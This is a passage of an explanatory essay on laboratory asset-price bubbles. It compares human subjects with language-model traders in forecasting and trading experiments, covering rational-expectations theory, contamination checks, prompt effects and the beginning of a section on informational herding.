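Under rational expectations, and with no noise in the price, every forecast equals the price that follows. Replacing the average forecast in the equation with the next price gives:

pₜ₊₁ = 1.05pₜ − 3

If the price never changes, *p* = 1.05*p* − 3, so the fundamental value is *p* = 3/0.05 = 60. At that price, the dividend of 3 is a return of 5%, the same as the bank pays.

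Subtracting 60 from both sides gives another group of solutions:

pₜ₊₁ − 60 = 1.05(pₜ − 60)

A price above 60 is therefore also consistent with rational expectations if its gap above 60 grows by 5% a round. At a price of 80, for example, the dividend is a return of 3.75%. The price must rise to 81 for the total return to reach 5%, and the gap then grows from 20 to 21. Economists call this a rational bubble. Everyone's forecast is correct, and nobody would do better by keeping the money in the bank.

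If the gap grows faster than that, the forecasts must have been too low. A price of 80 means the average forecast for the next round was 81. If the gap grows by 30%, the next price is 86, so the average forecast was 5 too low. At a price of 160, the same growth makes the average forecast 25 too low, and a participant who made that forecast earns nothing. Rational expectations rule out errors that are consistently in one direction, so researchers treat growth significantly above 5% as a sign of a speculative bubble.

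The two kinds of bubble grow at different speeds. A price of 80 takes about ten rounds to reach 300 at 30% a round, but 51 rounds at 5%, which is longer than the whole experiment.

A rational bubble should also end differently, by dropping to 60 as soon as it reaches the limit and staying there. Once everyone knows that no forecast can exceed 1,000, a price close to that limit can't rise fast enough to make up for its low dividend return, so no rational buyer would pay it. This creates a lower limit, and the same reasoning applies to each new limit until only a price of 60 is left.

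### What people did

Five of the six human groups formed bubbles. When forecasts reached 1,000, the trend reversed and the price crashed, but it didn't settle at 60.

Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) reanalysed these markets in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*. In four of the five groups with bubbles, the gap above 60 grew by 25% to 36% a round, far above the rational rate. In the fifth it grew by 105%, but that estimate comes from only nine rounds. The original study could not rule out a rational bubble in that group, but Bao and colleagues narrowly rejected one.

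In *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012) found that the price's growth rate increased as the price rose in the three groups whose bubbles lasted long enough to analyse. One of these bubbles stalled briefly after a participant apparently misplaced a decimal point.

Six markets are a small benchmark, and they differed a lot. The price was on average 93% above the fundamental value in the calmest group and 410% above it in the most extreme. Bao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 21 to 32 people in each market. Bubbles formed in six of seven markets, and in five of those they peaked in rounds 13 to 16, compared with rounds 22 to 38 in the original groups. Bao and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference. A model can therefore fail to match the speed of the 2008 bubbles and still behave within the range seen in people.

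### Three kinds of behaviour among the models

In *Machine Spirits* (April 2026), Saxena and colleagues ran the experiment with 15 models from Alibaba, Ai2, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. All the participants in a market were the same model. The prompt repeated the original instructions, adding only an answer format and a request for a written reason. Each model played between 6 and 20 markets, with a temperature of 1 and a memory of two rounds. The researchers counted a market as a bubble if its price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds in a row.

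GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash forecast the fundamental value or a number very close to it. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 in every round.

Another seven models formed no bubbles but also did not fit rational expectations: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-7B, the version of OLMO 3 without extended reasoning, and two small versions of DeepSeek's R1. Their average prices were between 4% below and 26% above the fundamental value. For each model, at least 79% of the simulated subjects made biased forecasts. The test for bias fits a straight line to the prices and forecasts. If a subject's forecasts are right on average at every level, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

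The other five models formed bubbles:

| Measure | People | Qwen3-14B | o3-mini | OLMO-Think | Qwen3-32B | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets run | 6 | 20 | 6 | 17 | 15 | 6 |
| Average overpricing | 240% | 325% | 617% | 608% | 212% | 142% |
| Average highest price | 790 | 919 | 913 | 954 | 428 | 810 |
| Range of the middle half of prices | 214 | 279 | 458 | 666 | 229 | 63 |
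| Markets with a bubble | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Rounds from start to peak | 15.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Rounds from peak to half the peak | 3.2 | 8.6 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Bubbles shown to be speculative | 80% | 95% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 17% |
| Biased forecasters | 69% | 75% | 83% | 95% | 40% | 22% |

Overpricing is how far the average price is above 60, as a percentage of 60, so 240% means an average price of 204. A bubble starts when the price rises above 60 and stays there until the peak. Both durations are for the first bubble in each market.

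o3's low figure for speculative bubbles does not mean that its bubbles were rational. A price growing 5% a round would have to start above 220 to reach even 300 in eight rounds. The test uses only the prices before the rise first slows, so it probably had too little data if o3's prices rose in a few uneven jumps.

Except for Qwen3-32B, each model's markets either always formed a bubble or never did. Copies of the same model often disagreed within a round, but this rarely changed the market's outcome.

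### How close Qwen3-14B comes to people

Saxena and colleagues single out Qwen3-14B as the most similar to people. Its overpricing, its spread of prices, and its shares of speculative bubbles and biased forecasters are all fairly close to the human figures. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in 56 of 58 runs across nine combinations of temperature and memory, so the match didn't come from choosing favourable settings.

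The similar height is only limited evidence that the models behave like people, because the experimenters' limit on forecasts keeps any price from rising above 955. If forecasters keep extrapolating, prices will end up somewhere near that ceiling whatever their reasoning, as they did with o3-mini and OLMO-Think. With a limit of 5,000, the peaks might have been very different for people and models.

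The shape of the bubble is a better test, and Qwen3-14B does worse on it. Its bubbles took less than half as long as the human ones to reach their peak, and then almost three times as long to lose half their height. The faster rise may matter less, since the larger human groups also formed bubbles quickly, in roughly a dozen rounds after the price passed 60. The slow fall is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who used copies of Qwen3-14B to test ways of ending a bubble would be testing them on bubbles that last much longer than human ones.

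Qwen3-14B fits people better than any rational-expectations solution. A rational bubble with the right starting point can match the average human overpricing, but it then has the wrong shape, and its forecasters are unbiased by definition. Saxena and colleagues conclude that language models like Qwen3-14B may be better substitutes for people than the rational forecasters of economic theory.

This is true but sets a low bar, because economists already have better models of these markets than rational expectations. Bao and colleagues used a version of the rule-switching program that had matched human prices in the earlier forecasting markets. It reproduced the typical human price pattern over 50 rounds without using any human data along the way. A language model would have to improve on that program to be worth using here, and the study doesn't compare the two.

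### Switching the reasoning off

Qwen3-14B can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the user can turn this off without changing the model. All 20 markets with reasoning on formed speculative bubbles, but none of the 40 with it off did. The forecasts without reasoning were still not rational, since 90% of the simulated subjects were biased.

The researchers then kept reasoning off and instructed the models to look for trends in the trend, for example by fitting a curve or working with percentage changes. Bubbles returned in 52% of 40 markets. Reasoning therefore contributes to bubbles at least partly by making the models extrapolate more forcefully, although the longer prompt may have had other effects as well.

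In the ultimatum game, Kitadai and colleagues linked stronger reasoning to play that was closer to theory and less human. In this forecasting market, reasoning moved Qwen3-14B away from the fundamental value and towards the human result. It is hard to say in general whether more reasoning makes a simulated subject more human, because that depends on whether people usually err by thinking too little or by extrapolating too cleverly.

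Some evidence suggests that people in these markets do the latter. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2026), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, gave participants in Amsterdam more or less time for each forecast. Those in a hurry tended to rely on the last price alone, while those with more time extrapolated the trend, and prices stayed closer to the fundamental value under time pressure. The effect goes in the same direction as removing a model's reasoning, although that is not the same as hurrying a person, and this experiment included robot traders that pulled the price back when it strayed. Bubbles also tended to shrink over the study's roughly 150 rounds, even without time pressure. Models that match people over 50 rounds may therefore match only the early part of their learning.

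### Are middling models the bubble-makers?

Saxena and colleagues propose that a model forms bubbles if it is moderately capable and extrapolates aggressively. A weak model can't work out an accelerating trend, while a strong one calculates the fundamental value and forecasts that.

The researchers measured capability by averaging scores on three tests: Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, a 2025 mathematics competition, and a set of scientific programming problems. To measure aggressiveness, they showed every model the same gently accelerating prices, from 53.65 in round 1 to 67.47 in round 6, and asked for the price in round 8. Extending a straight line through the last two prices gives about 75. Models that forecast higher prices and had middling test scores were the ones that formed bubbles.

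The pattern is plausible, but it comes from these 15 models, and no one has tested it on new ones. OpenAI's o3 also does not fit it well, because Saxena and colleagues count o3 among the frontier or near-frontier models, yet it formed a bubble in every run. Only the reasoning switch experiment changed a model's ability directly. It covers one model, and the switch probably raised that model's capability and its willingness to extrapolate at the same time.

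If the claim is right, researchers who want human-like bubbles from single-model markets will have to keep using older or smaller models. The auction experiments had a similar problem, because the best bidders made too few errors to show which format people find easier.

### Six different models in one market

The researchers next built a market of six simulated subjects, each running on a different model. Two of the models always formed bubbles on their own (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two never did but made biased forecasts (Gemma 3 27B and a small R1), and two forecast the fundamental value (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash). The researchers ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

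| What happened | Markets |
| --- | --- |
| Bubble, with the large swings in the first half | 15 |
| Bubble, with large swings in both halves | 5 |
| Bubble, with the large swings in the second half | 6 |
| No bubble, but noticeable swings | 9 |
| No bubble, and little movement | 15 |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 markets, although only two of the six models formed them reliably on their own. Lower temperatures did not remove the variation. For example, 11 of 20 markets had a bubble at a temperature of 0.3. The variation therefore seems to come mainly from the mixture of models rather than the randomness of each answer.

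Mixing models produces markets that vary, as human markets do and most single-model markets don't. But this mixture formed bubbles in about half of its markets, while people formed them in five of six. A different choice of six models could give almost any rate, and Saxena and colleagues tried only this mixture of six. When they put five copies of Qwen3-14B in a market with one other model, a bubble formed every time.

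### Leaving the fundamental value

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had forecast 60 among copies of themselves. In those markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both began at the fundamental value and then switched to trend following. Switching was right because the sixth forecaster has only a sixth of the influence on the average, so 60 is a bad forecast when the other five predict 200.

GPT-5 Mini changed gradually, first blending the fundamental value with the trend and later relying on the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to write about what the other forecasters were probably doing, and based its own forecast on that. The results were as follows:

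| Market | Rounds to peak | Rounds to half the peak | Sixth forecaster's points per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six copies of Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
| Five copies and Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |
| Five copies and GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the copies of Qwen3-14B in its markets, which averaged 388 points, but GPT-5 Mini earned less than the copies in its markets, which averaged 406. Both models earned far less than the maximum of 1,300, so neither came close to predicting the copies correctly. Gemini 3 Flash made the bubbles shorter and sharper, and GPT-5 Mini slowed their growth.

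People have made the same switch. Bao and colleagues describe a participant who worked out that the share was worth 60 and forecast 60 for the first two rounds. When the market price turned out lower, she lowered her forecast and later began to follow the trend.

Gemini 3 Flash's constant forecast of 60 in the single-model market is therefore partly a response to five other forecasters who do the same. In a market of copies, the first forecasts of 60 produce a price of 60, which gives the model no reason to change its forecast. A researcher who rejected Gemini 3 Flash as a substitute for human subjects because this behavior looks unhuman would have missed that it adapts to a moving price much as some people do.

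The mixed market of six models also depended on this adaptation. In some runs the price rose well above 660, which would have been impossible if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting 60, even with the other four forecasting the maximum allowed.

### Models that recognise the experiment

The original paper appeared in 2008, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Saxena and colleagues checked for this contamination by searching the models' written reasons for telltale words, such as "laboratory" or the names of the original researchers. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment, give its main result and estimate how high the bubbles went, asking each question five times.

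| Model | Named the experiment | Gave the main result | Behaviour among copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Bubbles |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes | No bubbles, biased |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | Yes | Near 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Exactly 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | At or near 60 |
| The other ten | No | No | Mixed |

No model got the height right. Most guesses were between 100 and 300, but the true answer was close to 1,000. Two models' written reasons contained further signs. o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in its 1,800 reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its prompt.

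Saxena and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't drive their main results, because the models that recognised the experiment mostly did not copy the human outcome. Four of the five models that could state the experiment's main result formed no bubbles, which is a good argument against simple imitation.

Contamination could still have helped models find the fundamental value of 60, which any account of the experiment is likely to mention. All three models that settled at 60 could state the experiment's main result. They may have remembered the value, or they may have calculated 3/0.05, which is easy. Changing the dividend to 4 and the interest rate to 8% would make the fundamental value 50 and help to separate the two explanations, as Bin Tareaf's altered payoffs did for the ultimatum game.

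The problem is greatest for a model that does match people. When o3 forms a bubble, it may be extrapolating a trend as people do, or it may be producing the outcome it associates with these instructions. Prices in this market would be the same either way. But only extrapolation would help a researcher predict what people will do in a market that nobody has run, because that market has no published outcome for the model to draw on.

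Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognising the experiment, so its similarity to people is stronger evidence than o3's. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may absorb more from its training text than it can state when asked, and that text includes many stories about booms and crashes. But models also follow trends in tasks that don't resemble this experiment. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models the past returns of individual stocks, which tend to reverse over short periods. The models forecast that the trends would continue, and changes to the prompt did little to correct this.

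## Trading an asset whose value is known

In the two forecasting markets, a program did the trading, but bubbles also form when people trade for themselves and know the asset's value. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed this in *Bubbles, crashes, and endogenous expectations in experimental spot asset markets* (1988). Their subjects traded shares for cash over a fixed number of rounds. Each share paid a random dividend every round, and everyone knew the possible dividends and their probabilities. Prices still rose far above the fundamental value and then crashed.

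In the basic version of this design, the fundamental value falls over time because each round leaves fewer dividends to collect. Suppose a share pays an average of 24 cents a round for 15 rounds and is then worthless, and cash earns no interest. The share is worth $3.60 at the start and $1.20 after ten rounds. If the price stays at $3.60, it is by then three times the share's value, even though nobody has bid it up. This makes it hard to tell whether traders in such a market are chasing a rising price or have not noticed that the value is falling.

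A later version avoids this problem by keeping the value constant. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare people with language models. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trades for 30 rounds. At the end of each round, every share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last round, the experimenter buys back all the shares for 14 each.

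Each round, traders submit buy and sell orders at the same time, and a program picks the single price at which the most shares change hands. Nobody can borrow cash or sell shares they don't own. Orders must be within 20% of the last price, so the price would take at least four rounds to double.

### Why the share is worth 14

The value follows from backward induction, starting with round 30. A share held through that round pays an average dividend of 0.7 and a buy-back price of 14, or 14.70 in total. An amount of 14 kept in cash also grows to 14.70, so a trader who cares only about average earnings should pay up to 14 for a share. In round 29, the share again pays 0.7 and is then worth 14, so the answer is the same. The argument works for every earlier round:

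Vₜ = (0.7 + Vₜ₊₁) / 1.05 = (0.7 + 14) / 1.05 = 14

Here *Vₜ* is the value in round *t*. It stays constant only because the experimenters chose a buy-back price that keeps it constant. If they bought the shares back for 20, a share would be worth 19.71 in the last round and less in earlier rounds.

At a price of 28, the dividends are a poor reason to hold the share. They return 2.5% a round, half of what cash earns, and the buyer also loses half the purchase price at the end. This is what a trader with 28 units would have after the buy-back, on average, if all dividends earned interest:

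| Rounds left | Keeps 28 in cash | Buys one share at 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.40 | 14.70 |
| 10 | 45.61 | 22.80 |
| 30 | 121.01 | 60.51 |

A buyer who pays 28 and holds the asset to the end finishes with half as much as they would have by keeping the cash, however many rounds are left. Paying 28 makes sense only for someone who expects to sell at a higher price. The price would have to reach 28.70 in the next round for the buyer to earn as much as the interest on cash.

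The known buy-back price rules out the rational bubbles that were possible in the forecasting market. No rational trader pays more than 14 in round 30, so nobody who expects rational buyers in round 30 pays more than 14 in round 29, and so on back to the first round. Anyone who pays more than 14 is either making a mistake or expecting another trader to make one.

A bubble also can't make the traders richer as a group, because high prices only move money between them. The average trader ends with about (100 + 4 × 14) × 1.05³⁰, or 674 units, whatever happens to the price.

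### People and six models in the same market

Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with 342 people in total, some from Caltech and others recruited online. The price averaged 31, more than twice the fundamental value, and peaked at 102. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (Henning and Camerer, 2026) describes bubbles of about three times the fundamental value that crashed towards the end.

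Each simulated market had 20 copies of one model, and each of the six models traded in three markets. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. The prompt closely followed the instructions given to human subjects and told each copy to maximise its earnings. The copies could also write plans and insights in two text files, which the program showed them in the next round.

The researchers measured mispricing by subtracting 14 from each price, squaring the result and averaging over the rounds. A constant price of 16 would score 4. The square root of this score is the typical distance from 14. They also calculated how closely each model's prices rose and fell with the average human price, and judged whether its markets looked most like rational, human or erratic trading.

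| Traders | Mean squared deviation | Typical distance from 14 | Correlation with people | Judged closest to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (average price path) | 429.8 | 20.7 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 0.49 | Human |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 0.56 | Human |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 | −0.11 | Human |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 | −0.40 | Erratic |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Rational |
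| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.00 | Rational |

The figure for GPT-3.5 may be wrong, because its prices averaged 16.48 with a standard deviation of 0.92, which implies a mean squared deviation of about 7. With either figure, human prices were much further from the fundamental value than any model's. The human figure understates the difference, because averaging 19 markets smooths out their separate booms and crashes. The mean and standard deviation of all the human prices imply a mean squared deviation of about 570.

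The labels in the last column are less reliable than the prices. Henning and colleagues sorted the markets largely by looking at the price charts and set no threshold for a bubble. They called Mistral Large human-like because its price rose and then crashed, although its bubble was small and its correlation with the human price was negative. GPT-3.5's price rose steadily and never crashed, which also happened in a few human markets. A high correlation with the human price is also weak evidence of similarity, because correlation ignores the size of price changes. A price that rises from 14 to 15 and falls back correlates perfectly with one that rises from 14 to 42 and falls back on the same schedule.

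Three markets per model is a very small sample. The 20 copies in a market all react to the same prices, so each model provides three independent observations, not 60. Three are enough to show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually stayed near 14 with this prompt, but too few to estimate how often they would form a bubble.

Unlike the models, people had 20 seconds to enter their orders and also chose between lotteries after each round. The time limit probably did not cause their bubbles, since time pressure made bubbles smaller in a forecasting market. The low stakes may have mattered more. At 200 units to the dollar, the average participant earned about $3.40 of a roughly $30 total from trading, so someone who paid far too much for a few shares lost very little real money.

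### Forecasting a boom without trading on it

GPT-3.5's forecasts were much more bubble-like than its prices. The price in its markets averaged 16.5, but its forecasts for ten rounds ahead averaged 25.3. If the traders had acted on these forecasts, they would have competed to buy shares. Instead, they almost stopped trading towards the end, whereas people usually traded more as the end approached. In a forecasting market, the program would have turned the same forecasts into demand and pushed up the price. Whether a model forms bubbles can therefore depend on whether it has to place the orders itself.

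Henning and colleagues also found that most of the models forecast prices more accurately than people did. This is weak evidence of the models' skill, because a price that barely moves is easy to forecast.

The researchers say the models' trading strategies varied less than people's because the copies differed little in wealth. The variance of portfolio values was between 23 and 50, so a typical copy was 5 to 7 units from the average. But wealth is a poor measure of strategy when the price is close to 14. At that price, a share and 14 units of cash have the same expected return, so a trader who buys constantly and one who sells everything will finish with similar amounts. Counting orders would be a better test of whether the copies traded alike.

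### One bubble in three mixed-model markets

The researchers also put four copies of each model into a market of 24 traders and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs. In the third, it formed a bubble with a human-like shape but a lower peak, and trading picked up near the end. As in the mixed-model forecasting markets, the same group of models could produce either outcome. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of bubbles is about 1% to 91%.

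No model did much better than the others. Average final wealth ranged from 669 units for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, a difference of 3%. Traders can gain or lose little when prices are near 14, so this result can't show which model would do best in a large bubble.

### Fourteen models that were told the value

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) adapted the same design but seems to reach the opposite conclusion, describing its simulated traders as strikingly consistent with human investors. The study tested 14 models, the newest from around mid-2025, in markets that ran for 20 rounds instead of 30. Single-model markets had 20 copies of the model, and mixed markets had 12 copies of each of two models.

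The prompt described each copy as a "rational, profit-maximizing participant". It also gave the calculation 0.7/0.05 and stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Many of the models formed bubbles anyway:

| Model | Mean squared deviation, alone | Mean squared deviation, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 33.0 |
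| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Cogito v2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all the models, the price rose in the early rounds and later fell, as it does among people. But no model came close to the human figure of 429.8. Even Llama 3.1's price was typically only 10.7 away from 14, about half as far as the average human price.

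Closely related models behaved very differently. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest deviation, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, priced the share at almost exactly 14. Newer versions were not always closer to 14, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet deviated more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Markets that mixed two models often had a deviation between those of the two models alone, but sometimes the bubble-prone model led the other to trade at inflated prices too.

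The market price can also be accurate when nobody is trading. If no buyer bids as much as any seller asks, the program reports the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask as the market price. In the single-model markets, the variance of wealth was zero among copies of DeepSeek V3 and among copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Dividends are random, so copies with different numbers of shares would soon have differed in wealth. The copies can therefore hardly have traded. Not trading is reasonable for identical traders who all think the share is worth 14, but a researcher can't use such a market to study how people trade.

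### Habits that resemble people's

Ouyang and Sui base their claim of human-likeness mainly on patterns in the traders' behavior. One is the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen. A simulated trader whose shares were worth more than it had paid for them was about two to five percentage points more likely to be a net seller, depending on what else the researchers controlled for.

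This habit is usually a mistake in a real stock market, because the price an investor paid for a share has no bearing on what it will do next, but selling at a gain may be sensible in this market. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the starting shares at 14, the fundamental value, so a trader who has never bought a share has a gain exactly when the price is above that value, which is when a rational trader should sell. They controlled for each trader's price forecasts but not for the gap between the price and 14, so the result is weak evidence of a human bias.

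The evidence for trend following is better. After the price rose by 10% in one round, the simulated traders' forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds were about four to six percentage points higher. A trader who expected the share to return to 14 should have lowered their forecast. Chen and colleagues found a similar tendency in forecasts for individual stocks, and here it persisted even though the prompt stated the fundamental value.

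The traders who expected higher returns were also more likely to buy, and Ouyang and Sui describe this link as much stronger than among human investors. They cite earlier research in which people's portfolios responded only weakly to their stated expectations, possibly because of inattention, trading costs or inertia.

This difference may partly come from the format of the answers. A model writes its forecasts and then its orders in one response, and each new piece of text depends on what it has already written. Ouyang and Sui give this as a likely cause. In the human markets of Henning and colleagues, people placed their orders first and stated their forecasts on the next screen. The investors in the earlier research were also managing real portfolios, not trading in a laboratory. A comparison with the 342 human subjects, who gave orders and forecasts under almost the same rules, would be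 much more informative.

GPT-3.5 may be an exception to the tight link, given its high forecasts and lack of trading in the earlier study. It was not among the 14 models Ouyang and Sui tested.

### Patterns in the whole market

Smith, Suchanek and Williams found that prices tend to rise after a round in which bids exceed offers. The same was true of the simulated markets, where an excess of 50 bids over offers predicted a price increase of about 0.4 to 0.9 units in the next round.

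Matching this result is a fairly easy test. If many traders fail to buy at the current price and return with similar orders in the next round, the price will tend to rise whatever their reasons for buying. Traders can therefore produce the pattern without human psychology, just as random traders reached high efficiency in the double auction without it.

The simulated traders also traded more when their forecasts differed more, as theories of human markets predict. This is evidence that the forecasts are connected to the trading, but many kinds of trader would show the same pattern, because trade depends on disagreement.

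Ouyang and Sui argue that models can't simply copy patterns of this kind from their training data, because the patterns come from the interaction of many traders. This is a good argument against a model reproducing a memorized price path. But the training data could still contaminate individual decisions, since a model could have learned from it that traders chase rising prices. They acknowledge that their experiment can't settle the question.

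### What the traders wrote during bubbles

To find out what caused the bubbles, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model read the traders' notes and score them from 0 to 1 on each of 20 ideas from the research on bubbles. They counted any price above 14 as a bubble. During bubbles, the score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was about 0.2 higher, and the score for following momentum rose by almost as much.

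They conclude that the simulated traders often knew that the share was overpriced and bought it anyway. But some increase in these scores is inevitable, because a trader can hardly write about an overpriced share when the price is at or below 14. The notes did predict behaviour, since a trader whose written plan leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer than one whose plan was neutral. This makes the notes more useful than GPT-3.5's reasons in the earlier forecasting market, though it doesn't prove that the written reasons caused the trades.

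### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Henning and colleagues asked whether prices were as high as in human markets, while Ouyang and Sui asked whether certain relationships known from human markets were present. A simulated market can reproduce those relationships even if its prices stay much lower. Suppose the simulated price rises from 14 to 16 and falls back, while the human price rises to 42. The bubbles differ in size, but in both markets traders may forecast that the latest trend will continue, and rising prices may follow an excess of bids.

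The shared patterns are encouraging but not enough for a researcher to know whether a new rule would make bubbles smaller, because the rule's effect may depend on how large the bubble would be without it. For example, a limit on how much cash traders can spend might stop a price from reaching 42 but would do nothing in a market where the price never goes above 16.

The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because the prices themselves also differed between the studies. Both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the mean squared deviations in Ouyang and Sui's markets were about 35 times as large:

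| Model | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 27.6 |

The direction of the difference is surprising, since Ouyang and Sui told their traders the exact value and Henning and colleagues did not, though they repeatedly warned theirs that shares bought for more than 14 might be redeemed at a loss. The number of rounds and much of the wording also differed, and the model versions may have as well. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so neither set of figures can yet be treated as a stable property of the two models. The claim that GPT-4o doesn't form bubbles is true of only one version of the experiment.

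The other studies don't resolve this question. Saxena and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Muntoni found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and Wang and colleagues found that newer reasoning models traded on the fundamental value. Both results fit those of Henning and colleagues. But Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 study by Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning effort reduced speculation in a related game without eliminating it.

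Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated bubbles in a market with no end date, and also simulated a market in which the price starts below the fundamental value. The market with no end date lacks the known final payment that makes the value of 14 easy to work out. But the simulations were designed to explore theories of finance, and they don't show how much models differ from human traders.

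### Prompts that enlarge or shrink the bubble

Ouyang and Sui also changed the size of the bubbles by changing the instructions. For each of their 20 ideas, they wrote one prompt that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave the prompt to every trader in the market. The results appear to be average prices, compared with a benchmark of 16.96 in markets without the extra prompt. These are some of the largest effects:

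| Idea in the prompt | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in a "new era" for prices | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fear of losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Most of the 20 ideas had weaker effects. Encouraging an idea raised the price by a statistically significant amount in only four cases, and discouraging one significantly lowered it in nine. Encouraging fear of losses almost eliminated the overpricing.

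The experiment shows that instructions can change prices, but it provides less evidence about what caused bubbles in the unmodified markets. A trader told to ride a bubble will probably help to create one, whether or not it would have thought of doing so itself. The discouraging prompts also did more than remove a bias. The one for momentum, for instance, told traders to prioritize the constant fundamental value, which would bring the price closer to 14 even if momentum had not caused the mispricing.

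Even the prompt that raised prices most produced an average price of 22.5, compared with 31.3 in the human markets. Ouyang and Sui weren't trying to match people, so a better prompt might close the gap. Henning and Camerer are working on this, and they see the present flaws of simulated subjects as problems for researchers to fix rather than reasons to give up on the method. They also propose experiments that would be impractical with people, such as a market that runs for 1,000 rounds, though a prompt tuned on 30-round markets might not work in one that long.

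## Following other traders or one's own information

All the traders in the last section's asset markets had the same information about the share. But traders often know different things and can learn from what others do. If several people have just bought a share, they may have had good news, so a trader with mildly bad news may do best to ignore that news and buy too. Economists call this informational herding. It differs from trend following in forecasts, which doesn't require anyone to disregard private information.

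In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of when people follow others instead of their own information. *Steering the Herd* (2025) restates the main result. As long as earlier actions are weaker evidence than a person's own signal, each new action reveals the signal behind it. Once the earlier actions are stronger evidence, everyone acts alike whatever their signal, and later actions add no information. This is called an information cascade, and people in one can settle on the wrong choice if the first few signals were misleading.

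### When to ignore a signal

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested whether traders follow others or their own information. Their subjects were 32 employees of financial institutions in London, who traded in groups of eight. The asset was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A trader's private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, had a 70% chance of being correct.

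In each round, one trader could buy or sell a unit at a price set by a computerised market maker, or do nothing. The others saw the action but not the trader's signal. Before the computer picked the trader, all participants said what they would do if their signal was white and if it was blue. Someone who would buy on either signal after a run of purchases is ignoring their own information, so these answers showed herding directly.

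Suppose the first two traders both buy. If they followed their signals, both signals were white. A white signal is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely when the asset is worth 100 as when it is worth 0. Two white signals therefore make the odds 2.33² = 5.44 to 1 that the asset is worth 100, which gives an expected value of 84.5. If the third trader sees a blue signal, the odds fall back to 2.33 to 1 and the expected value to 70. The third trader can then expect to gain by buying if the price is below 70 and by selling if it is above 70.

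In the first treatment, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, and therefore draws the same conclusion from the two purchases and sets the price at 84.5. The third trader should sell, because the asset is worth only 70 to them. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best.

In the second treatment, the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news, and gives it a probability of only 15%. Without news, the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. With news, each trader has a signal with a probability of 95%. The market maker therefore treats a purchase as informed with a probability of 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14%, and otherwise as the choice of a random trader, who buys a third of the time:

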